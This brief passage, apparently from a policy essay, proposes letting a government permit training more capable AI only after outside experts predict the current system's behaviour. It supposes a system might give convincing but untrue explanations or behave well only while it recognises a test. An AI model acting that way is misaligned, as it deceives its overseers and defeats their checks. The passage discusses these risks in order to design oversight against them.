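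A government that didn't know which kind of gap it faced could let a company train a more capable system only after outside experts had explained a random sample of the current system's decisions and correctly predicted what it would do in new cases. The predictions matter more than the explanations, because a capable system could learn to produce explanations that satisfied the experts but weren't true. A system that recognised the test could still behave predictably until it passed, so the experts would need to include some cases that it couldn't tell apart from ordinary work.
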